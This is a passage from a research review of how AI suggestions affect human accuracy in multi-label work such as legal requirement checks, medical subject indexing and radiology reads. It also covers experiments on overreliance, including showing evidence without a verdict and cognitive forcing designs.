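The results of these two studies conflict less than their conclusions do. In the Scandinavian trial, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on long notes runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 20, which includes gains as large as the one in Taiwan. In Taiwan, five of the eight coders were faster with suggestions and three were slower, by up to two and a half minutes in either direction. Both results are consistent with modest gains in speed and accuracy. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their cases were too simple to show a time saving, since the coders said a case normally took them 20 to 40 minutes.

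### Legal requirements in debt cases

The court experiment by Worledge and colleagues is larger and has a better comparison group. Law students checked seven legal requirements in each debt case, with or without recommendations from a language model. Each recommendation came with a short explanation and quotations from the court files, which students could open at the relevant page.

The last two columns of the table count mistakes in 204 reviews, first without recommendations and then with them. These counts were calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. A false alarm is a requirement that the student rejected although the case satisfied it, and a missed defect is one that the student wrongly approved.

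| Requirement | Students alone | Model alone | Students with recommendations | False alarms | Missed defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% | 42 → 23 | 3 → 1 |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 26 → 9 | 3 → 2 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 25 → 9 | 6 → 7 |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% | 22 → 11 | 3 → 3 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 10 → 4 | no defects |
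| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 7 → 3 | no defects |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 13 → 18 | 7 → 1 |

With recommendations, students' average accuracy rose from 88.3% to 93.6%, and they spent about 26% less time on each requirement. The model alone averaged about 92.7%. Students with recommendations did slightly better than the model overall and on six of the seven requirements, but Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant.

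Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 145 to 77. Students working alone often rejected a case because they had not found a piece of evidence, and the quotations probably made such evidence easier to find. Accuracy rose most on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. Missed defects fell only from 22 to 14, and six of the eight additional defects caught came from checking the request against the complaint. On that requirement, students with recommendations also raised more false alarms, so they may just have become more willing to reject.

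Students caught most of the model's mistakes. But for several requirements, unassisted students were right somewhat more often on the cases the model got wrong, so the recommendations misled some people. Worledge and colleagues found only a few such cases per requirement, and the students gained more from correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones. However, the students used the assistant for only one session, and court staff who used it for months might check it less.

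The pattern of omissions seen in the medical notes did not appear here, possibly because the form made students answer a question about every requirement and the model gave a recommendation on each one. Asking about every label is practical for seven labels but not for a catalogue of 72,000 codes. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the unanswered requirements as satisfied. In a court with less time per case, that default could lead to missed defects.

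### Subject headings for medical articles

Librarians have used suggestions to help them assign labels for more than 20 years. Indexers at the US National Library of Medicine gave each article in its MEDLINE database about 13 subject headings from a list that has grown to some 30,000. In the library's *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI* (2002), volunteers tried headings suggested by its Medical Text Indexer software so that the library could judge whether the suggestions made the work easier. The library began using the software the same year.

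At first, the library's tool suggested long lists of headings so that indexers could pick the ones they wanted. Krithara, Mork and colleagues (2023), in *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature*, report that about 30% of the suggestions were right between 2007 and 2010. Around 2010, indexers told the library that the lists made them doubt their own work. When they saw an unexpected heading, they could not tell whether it was a bad suggestion or something they had missed, so they went back to the article. The library then shortened the lists, and the share of suggestions that were right soon rose to about 50%. Going back to the article took time but may have prevented omissions, and Krithara and colleagues give no figures on whether indexers missed more headings once the lists were shorter.

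Indexers consulted the suggestions for 16% of articles in 2002 and 62% in 2014, according to *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017). The library paid its contract indexers by the article, so they had little reason to consult a tool that slowed them down. Some experienced indexers rarely used it because they worked faster on their own. Staff felt that it helped newcomers learn the job more quickly.

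*Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 publications about the MTI software. It reports that indexers used 70–80% of the software's top ten suggestions and that less experienced indexers appeared to rely on it heavily. The review's findings about indexers concern usage and opinions. They show that indexers found the suggestions useful, but they don't show that indexers became more accurate, because the review cites no comparison of their accuracy with and without suggestions.

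Evidence from other libraries is similar. In *Cataloger acceptance and use of semiautomated subject recommendations*, Hahn had cataloguers judge how useful suggested headings were. In *Leave the Judgment to Me*, a cataloguer compared AI suggestions with their own work and suspected that starting from the suggestions would have made their analysis of a book too superficial. The AI's proposed main subject was one the cataloguer had initially judged irrelevant. This is one person's impression, but it describes the same risk that Levy and colleagues measured in medical notes.

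The library has since automated MEDLINE indexing. According to Giustini and colleagues, people still review about a third of the records, partly to add concepts that the software missed. The title of one recent article, *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, describes the same problem. A reader who searches by subject heading will unknowingly miss any article that lacks that heading.

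### Measuring omissions separately

Omissions need a separate check because reviewing the assigned labels cannot reveal them. Routine records of how people use suggestions show which ones were accepted, changed or deleted, but not which labels both the person and the model missed. Asking annotators whether they missed anything doesn't solve this, as the clinicians' misplaced confidence in their own thoroughness shows.

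Showing evidence for a suggested label does not solve the problem either. *MKE-Coder* (2025) describes a system for Chinese medical records that displays supporting passages beside each suggested code. The paper lists as one benefit that coders can trust a fully supported code without reading the entire record. That may be safe for confirming the code, but a coder who reads only a passage about pneumonia will miss a thyroid condition recorded elsewhere.

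Some developers prefer to suggest too many codes rather than too few. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) gives the reason that coders remove extra codes more easily than they notice missing ones. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) describes a model that finds most of the relevant codes but adds many wrong ones. The paper suggests that such a list could still support coders, but it did not measure how they would work with one.

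The results from the medical notes fit the claim that removing wrong labels is easier than adding missing ones. Participants kept 17% of wrong pre-filled labels and a third of unnecessary boxes, but missed 42% of the phrases without a suggestion. Yet Levy and colleagues recommend limiting pre-filled labels to those that are likely to mark a real concept. The best choice depends on the form of the suggestions, because extra entries on a shortlist mainly take up time, as they did at the National Library of Medicine, while extra pre-filled labels may stay in the record as errors.

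An organisation can measure the omissions that suggestions cause by comparing how often coders with and without suggestions assign the correct labels that the model missed. The gold standard for this test has to come from people who have not seen the suggestions, or it may lack the same labels.

Such a test can be fairly small if the effect is as large as in the medical notes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 74% to 58%, each group needs about 130 correct labels that the model did not suggest. If records have 14.5 codes on average and the model leaves out 24% of them, that is about 40 records per group. The real number will be higher, because codes in the same record, or by the same coder, are not independent. The test also needs more records if the model leaves out fewer codes. If it left out only 5%, each group would need about 180 records.

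## Reading medical scans for many findings

Doctors who see a model's list of suspected findings detect more of what is on a scan, according to studies from the companies that make the models. An independently funded experiment with 227 radiologists found no improvement on average, because the model's predictions improved accuracy on some scans and reduced it on others. These results are compatible, since the studies tested different models and measured accuracy differently.

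### Many possible findings on one scan

Reading a scan is a multi-label task because a scan can show any number of findings. One chest X-ray may show an enlarged heart, fluid around a lung and a misplaced tube, and another may show nothing abnormal. Buchlak, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model*, listed 214 findings for brain CT scans, 192 specific and 22 broad. The scans in their test had a median of seven findings each, so a typical finding appeared on only a few percent of scans.

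Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, cite estimates that physicians miss findings on about 30% of abnormal scans. One cause is satisfaction of search, in which a reader (the doctor interpreting the scan) who has found one abnormality becomes more likely to miss another. Readers also overlook what they do not expect. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe in which 83% of radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

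A model that checks every scan for every finding could alert readers to findings they missed, but it also gives many false alerts for rare findings. Suppose a finding is present on 1% of scans, and a model detects it on 90% of those scans and wrongly reports it on 10% of the others. In 1,000 scans, the model gives 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones. Buchlak and colleagues included a finding in their model only if at least 20% of the alerts for it could be correct, which still allows up to four false alerts for every correct one.

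### How reader studies measure accuracy

Most of these studies use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Readers give each possible finding a confidence score. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with the finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a reader might score two scans with a fracture 6 and 2, and two scans without one 3 and 1. The scan with the fracture has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

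An AUC of 0.7 can mean that a reader misses most cases. A reader who notices a finding only 40% of the time, never reports it wrongly, and gives all the remaining scans the lowest score has an AUC of 0.70. AUC also measures only how scans are ranked, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a reader would raise in practice.

The usual design is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several readers interpret the same scans with and without the model. The two readings are weeks or months apart so that readers forget the scans, but this washout period does not remove the effect of practice.

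### Brain scans with 189 specific findings

In Buchlak and colleagues' study, 32 radiologists from Vietnam read 2,848 brain scans and rated their confidence in every finding on a seven-point scale. At least four months later, they read the same scans again with the model's suggestions and confidence scores. For some findings, the model also coloured the relevant part of the image.

With the model, readers' average AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.79 on the 22 broad findings and from 0.68 to 0.72 on 189 of the 192 specific ones. The other three were too rare to score. The gains were largest for subtle findings. In one case shown in the paper, 30 of the 32 radiologists missed a stroke when reading alone, and 26 detected it with the model. For watershed infarcts, a kind of stroke that is hard to see on CT, AUC rose from 0.57, little better than guessing, to 0.68.

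The developers also set how readily the model raised an alert for each finding. For critical findings, they accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cases. This shifted readers' answers in the same direction, and their recall on critical findings rose markedly without a loss of precision.

Accuracy got worse on some findings, which the averages don't show. AUC rose significantly for 91 of the 189 specific findings but fell for 17, significantly so for 16 of them. Buchlak and colleagues considered a fall clinically important only if it exceeded 0.05. By that standard, the model did harm on one finding, cerebellar agenesis, in which part of the brain is missing from birth. They could rule out a fall of more than 0.05 for 158 findings, but not for the other 31.

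The model covered only 144 of the specific findings, because the developers dropped 48 on which it performed poorly. Readers therefore had no suggestions for about 45 of the 189 findings. If the declines were mostly among these 45, readers may have stopped looking for what the model did not list, as people with pre-filled labels did in Levy and colleagues' experiment on medical notes. The article does not compare the findings the model covered with those it did not.

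Annalise.ai, which sells the model, is the first affiliation listed on the paper. The design also slightly favours the model, because each radiologist had practised by reading all 2,848 scans unassisted before seeing any suggestions.

### Chest X-rays

Annalise.ai funded a similar study of chest X-rays. In *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) had 20 radiologists read 2,568 cases with and without a model, three months apart. With the model, average AUC over 127 findings rose from 0.713 to 0.808. Accuracy improved significantly for 102 findings and was "non-inferior" for another 19, meaning that any decline was probably too small to matter. Seah and colleagues report no finding on which accuracy fell, although six findings belong to neither group.

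Anderson and colleagues tested a model from Imagen Technologies, whose staff took part in the study. The study used only eight categories, such as lungs, bones and hardware. Six radiologists and 18 doctors from emergency, family and internal medicine each read 238 cases twice, at least 28 days apart. Half of the cases came with the model's suggestions in the first session and the other half in the second, so practice cannot explain the result. With suggestions, readers' AUC rose from 0.773 to 0.874, and all 24 readers improved. They missed 41% fewer abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms. Radiologists' AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.900, and internal medicine doctors' from 0.800 to 0.895.

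This average could also hide declines in individual categories. Anderson and colleagues pooled all eight categories. About 63% of the labels for lungs were positive but only 5% of those for soft tissue, so a decline on soft tissue would barely change the average. Broad categories can also conceal omissions. A doctor who notices scarring in a lung but misses a tumour beside it has still correctly marked the lungs as abnormal.

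The table compares average AUC in the three studies.

| Study | Readers alone | Readers with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchlak and colleagues, 22 broad findings | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Seah and colleagues, 127 findings | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Anderson and colleagues, 8 categories | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Suggestions closed a third to a half of the gap between the readers and the model. (The last comparison is approximate, because Anderson and colleagues measured the model alone on a different set of 20,000 cases.) The remaining gap suggests that readers relied on the suggestions much less than they should have. Buchlak and colleagues argue instead that readers disagreed with the model where a scan was ambiguous. Part of the gap may also come from how accuracy is measured, since a model gives every scan a finely graded score, whereas readers may give the same lowest score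 to every finding they don't notice.

A model may be more accurate than radiologists on average but less accurate on particular findings. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compared Annalise.ai's chest X-ray software with radiologists' reports on 1,404 trauma patients, using CT scans as the gold standard. The software was better at detecting collapsed lungs, but the radiologists were better at detecting fractures of the collarbone, upper arm and shoulder blade. A radiologist who trusts such a model equally on every finding will rely on it too much for some findings and too little for others.

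### An experiment that found no average gain

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions from CheXpert, an academic model that estimates the probability of each of 14 chest findings from the X-ray alone. The study's 227 radiologists came from companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals and from a hospital group in Vietnam.

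Participants read cases under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the model's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Most participants saw each patient's case only once. A second group of 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. A third group of 35 read 50 cases first without predictions and then with them.

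For each finding, participants gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The gold standard was the average judgement of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai. The main analysis covered two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the model's but were no closer to the gold standard on average. The clinical history reduced their average distance from the gold standard by 4%. The specialists who set the gold standard had also seen the history, which may have made the history look more useful than it was and put the model at a disadvantage. But the result held under several other definitions of the right answer, including one based on the other participants'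 assessments.

A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the missing gain. Rajpurkar (2024) explains in *Reporting Summary* that about 4,000 readings would have been enough to detect an effect like the 1.5-point gain in a small pilot, and the experiment collected about 21,000. Agarwal and colleagues also found that practice with the software made radiologists faster but no more accurate. This suggests that the order of readings in the brain scan study casts more doubt on its reported time saving of 26.5 seconds per scan than on its gain in AUC.

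The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI predictions improved accuracy when they put the probability of a finding near zero, and lowered accuracy when the probability was intermediate. They also made radiologists more accurate if they were uncertain on their own, and less accurate if they had been confident, usually correctly, that a finding was absent. An ideal decision-maker would not lose accuracy this way, because they could ignore information that adds nothing.

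### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to radiologists giving the model's prediction too little weight and mistakenly treating it as independent of what they had already seen. The prediction and the radiologist's own reading come from the same X-ray, so they often rely on the same evidence.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A faint shadow appears on some of their X-rays, but also on some healthy patients' X-rays.

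| | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| No shadow | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A radiologist who sees the shadow should estimate a 30% chance of disease. If the model bases its prediction on the same shadow, it also gives 30%, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will reason that 30% is well above the usual 10% and raise the estimate above 30%.

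Bayes' rule gives the size of the mistake. A shadow is 3.86 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it (60% versus 15.6%), so seeing one multiplies the odds of disease by 3.86, from 100:900 to 60:140. Multiplying by 3.86 again for the model's prediction raises the odds to 1.65:1, or a probability of 62%.

The researchers estimated both errors with a formula that gives separate weights to the two sources:

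**log(final odds) = b × log(model's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the model's prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reader would calculate this ratio given what they had already seen, and would set both b and d to 1. In the version of the formula that fit the data best, radiologists ignored the overlap, and the weights were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would answer about 40%.

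In this example, the radiologist gives the model too little weight, which partly offsets the error from counting the shadow twice. Trusting the model more would move the radiologist's answer from 40% towards 62%, further from the correct 30%. Training that corrects only the underweighting could therefore make some readings worse.

The participants' answers fit this account. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether radiologists only revise upwards, perhaps from fear of being sued for a missed finding. They rejected this explanation because radiologists revised downwards when the model gave a finding a very low probability.

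The researchers inferred the two errors from a statistical model that they did not register in advance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which the AI gave recommendations instead of probabilities, also found that people gave the AI's advice too little weight. Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have since proposed clearly separating the roles of radiologist and model (Radiological Society of North America, 2025).

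### Which radiologists gained

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyses 140 participants from the same experiment, so its results are not independent evidence. It covers 15 findings and measures error as the difference between the probability a radiologist gave and the specialists' average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

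The predictions' effect on error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction for one radiologist to a 1.3-point increase for another. These differences matter because unassisted radiologists' average errors ranged only from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and unassisted accuracy did not predict who would benefit.

Unusually low scores tend to rise the next time, which can easily create a false link between weak unassisted performance and large gains. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more. The link was no longer significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements. Anderson and colleagues found larger gains among doctors from other specialties, but they grouped doctors by training instead of by score, so the two results are compatible.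 Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which people with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

The size and direction of the model's error made a much larger difference. The table shows how much the predictions reduced radiologists' error. Negative numbers mean radiologists did worse with the prediction than without it.

| Size of the model's error | All predictions | Model's probability too low | Model's probability too high |
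|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 points | +0.7 | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| 20–40 | −1.5 | +2.7 | −2.9 |
| 40–60 | −3.6 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 60–80 | −6.6 | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 | – | −16.8 |

These figures are good evidence that wrong predictions cause harm, because they compare assisted and unassisted readings within the same range of model error. The worst errors were rare, with 371 readings in the bottom row and about 176,000 in the top row. The pattern varied by finding, and it reversed for bacterial pneumonia and consolidation.

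Surprisingly, predictions that were moderately too low still helped. Perhaps radiologists had overlooked these findings, and even a low probability made them look again. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from this pattern, because the model's errors also depend on how hard a case is.

### When the model gives a wrong result

Other studies found much larger losses from wrong AI results, but most concern one diagnosis at a time. In one, reported in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This supports the idea that a missing alert discourages searching, since readers who examined the scan carefully and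 then deferred to the model would probably have looked at the cancers as much as before.

Researchers have also tested models with a deliberate, systematic bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Jabbour's team in which such a model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when clinicians also saw explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. In another study, described in an RSNA press release, physicians diagnosed correctly 85% to 93% of the time when the AI's advice was correct and 24% to 26% of the time when it was wrong, depending on the type of explanation. These figures do not show how much harm the advice did, because they include no diagnoses made without AI.

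*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists in routine practice used software that checks scans for blood clots in the lungs, a yes-or-no task. They agreed with 84.1% of the software's positive results and 97.2% of its negative ones, so they did not simply copy it. They kept looking after a negative result and reported a clot on nearly 3% of those scans, but these rates don't measure how many clots they missed.

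### Why gains, no gain and harm can all occur

The studies disagree partly because they measure accuracy differently. Agarwal and colleagues looked mainly at whether radiologists gave the right probability, while the company studies used AUC, which depends only on how readers rank scans. In Yu and colleagues' analysis of the same experiment, AUC over all 15 findings rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on average, except among the radiologists with the lowest unassisted scores. With AI predictions, radiologists also detected a larger share of true findings, though some raised more false alarms. The same experiment can therefore show no gain on one measure and a modest gain on another.

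The company models also had more room to improve readers' accuracy. Seah and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.71 for unassisted readers, and radiologists seldom have to name many of its 127 findings. CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85 on two broad findings that every radiologist knows well, and more than a fifth of the participants were already better than the model. Anderson and colleagues withheld patient information, so their readers had no information that the model lacked. Radiologists at work usually have the patient's history, which leaves less room for the model to help.

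Some of the gain in the company studies may also come from doctors learning how the labellers used each term. Anderson and colleagues used the same labelling method for the model's training data and the gold standard. A doctor who follows such a model will agree more often with that gold standard, even when another description of the scan is equally defensible. CheXpert's predictions did not have this advantage with the five Mount Sinai specialists, who assessed the test cases separately.

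A model that greatly reduces readers' accuracy when it is wrong can still improve their accuracy overall if it is rarely wrong. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers. If readers' detection rate falls by 32 points on those cancers, as in the mammography study, but rises by 5 points on the cancers the model marks, their overall detection rate changes by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 32 = +1.3 points. If the model missed 15% of cancers, the same effects would lower the overall rate by about half a point.

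Readers can rely too little on a model overall and still be harmed by its wrong results. Anyone who gives a model some weight will sometimes make a mistake because of it, even if they give it exactly the right weight. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the model too little weight overall, yet still lost accuracy when its predictions were uncertain, because they could not tell how much a prediction added to what they had already seen.

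## Why people accept wrong suggestions and what reduces it

People tend to accept wrong suggestions when the errors look plausible and are hard to check. The effort of correcting errors and a favourable view of AI also contribute, though the evidence for these is weaker. In experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were shown the evidence without the model's verdict, or when they had to think before seeing its answer. Both methods have drawbacks, and most of the experiments used tasks with one answer per item.

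### A test with 2,784 annotators

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowd workers check figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and one value "according to the AI", which the worker marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and based the errors on mistakes that language models make with such tables.

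Everyone checked the same ten tables. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- whether workers who rejected a value had to enter the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong suggestions. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI.

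The experiment had no unassisted group, so it shows which wrong suggestions people accepted but not whether they would have done better without suggestions. It also counted rejecting a wrong value as a success, even if the worker then entered another wrong value. Wrong suggestions were more common than in most real work, which favoured people who tend to reject suggestions. Rejecting all seven suggestions would have scored 57%, and accepting them all would have scored 43%.

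### Plausible errors and reliable models

Workers caught 82% of values with a spelling error, such as two confused digits. They caught about 77% of values that were in the table but belonged to another year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of values that broke one of the task's rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table, the suggested value was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

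These figures suggest that people notice visible errors but miss those that take reasoning to find. However, each figure comes from very few tables, and people might have found the same tables difficult without suggestions. The medical-notes experiment is stronger evidence that plausible labels mislead people, because it had an unassisted group. Its clinicians often settled for a related label when the right one was missing from the shortlist.

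People also have less reason to check a model that is usually right. In the customer-request experiment, workers accepted 26% of the stronger model's wrong first suggestions and 11% of the weaker model's, though the two models made different mistakes. Beck and colleagues tested first impressions more directly and found no meaningful effect. Workers whose first three suggestions were wrong treated the next seven much like workers whose first three were right.

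This may be because nobody told the workers which suggestions were wrong, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to become more careful. Ten tables are also too few to show what happens after months with a reliable model. These two experiments don't establish that a model's good record makes people careless, though that is plausible.

### The effort of checking and correcting

Beck and colleagues made rejecting a suggestion more work by requiring workers to enter the right value themselves. This led workers to accept more wrong suggestions but also to reject fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics.

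How requiring a correction affects accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the requirement makes people miss 4 more of every 100 wrong suggestions but wrongly reject 6 fewer of every 100 right ones. With a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5 points. With one that is right 30% of the time, it falls by 1 point. Even in the first case, the requirement may do more harm than good if a missed error is much more harmful than a needless correction.

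Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those that the first group rejects. They did not test this. It would remove the penalty for reporting an error, which is having to correct it, but the first group might then reject more suggestions that are right.

The effort of checking a suggestion has a clearer effect on whether people accept a wrong one than the effort of correcting it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted wrong exits more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so accepting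 a suggestion can be a reasonable choice rather than just a lapse of attention. Some of the increase may have come from people who tried to solve the larger maze and failed.

### Self-confidence and attitudes to AI

There is little evidence that people who doubt their own judgement accept more wrong suggestions. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the model's predictions helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident. Deferring to a model when unsure can be sensible, because people's own answers are most likely to be wrong then.

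The document experts who accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion were also more confident than those who overruled it. However, the experts reported their confidence after seeing the suggestion, which may have raised it. A better test would record confidence before people see the suggestion, then compare how often confident and unconfident people accept wrong suggestions.

The evidence on attitudes to AI is better. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, but also rejected more correct values. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. They describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance.

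Sceptics are not necessarily better annotators in general. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so a habit of rejecting suggestions helped. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same habit could lower accuracy. The researchers also did not assign people's attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of annotators, which seems safer than hiring only people who distrust AI.

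Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable attitudes, so an organisation that recruits crowd workers in the usual way may get people inclined to accept suggestions.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

One remedy is to show people the evidence a model found but not its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with crowd workers who judged whether single sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. Each sentence needed one judgement, so this was not a multi-label task.

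The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers compared people working unassisted with people using one of nine displays, each tested on a separate group of about 72 people on average. Eight displays showed different combinations of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score, and the ninth showed two opposing arguments.

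The main results cover 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence. The model was right on about 60% of them, and people working without its help were right more often.

| What people saw | Accuracy, all sentences | Accuracy, model right | Accuracy, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
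| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The figure of 45% is calculated from the others in its row and the model's accuracy.)

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong, which is overreliance in the strict sense.

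Showing a confidence score did not stop wrong suggestions from making people less accurate. With the score added to the full display, people were right 84% of the time when the model was right, but still did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Showing a verdict and a score without reasoning also reduced accuracy significantly. A verdict alone seemed to reduce it somewhat, but the difference could be due to chance. Confidence flags also had no visible benefit for clinicians in the medical-notes experiment.

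The researchers chose sentences on which the model was often wrong, so hiding the verdict is not always best. Compared with quotations alone, showing the reasoning and verdict added about 7 points when the model was right and subtracted about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, showing them would be better whenever the model was right more than about 73% of the time (19/(19 + 7)). Jain and colleagues found that some other displays outperformed quotations on sentences where the model's confidence was higher.

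The benefit also depended on the raters' experience. In a later round, when many raters had practised the task, unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences was 74.1%. Quotations no longer produced a significant gain, and the full display with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Raters also worked more slowly with every display than they did unassisted, even when the display improved accuracy.

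A multi-label version could show a medical coder relevant passages without naming any codes. The coder would then have to choose the codes, but might pay less attention to the rest of the record. The fact-checking experiment could not reveal this risk because each person had only one sentence to judge.

### Deciding first or slowing down

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they see the suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements.

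Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 crowd workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and then chose a replacement from a second list. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. Others had one of these designs:

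- They gave their own answer first and could then change it.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how often people identified the ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
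| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled accuracy, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also followed the AI less often when it was right. The designs raised accuracy by about 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the designs would have lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 19 = 2.6 points. They are therefore most useful where the model is often wrong or its errors are especially harmful.

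People also found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs with AI, the ones people liked and trusted least tended to be the ones they did best with when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only when they are likely to improve the decision, but did not test a system that does this.

They also report that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. That was true for the full task of choosing both ingredients, but both groups improved at identifying the ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, accuracy at identifying that ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others.

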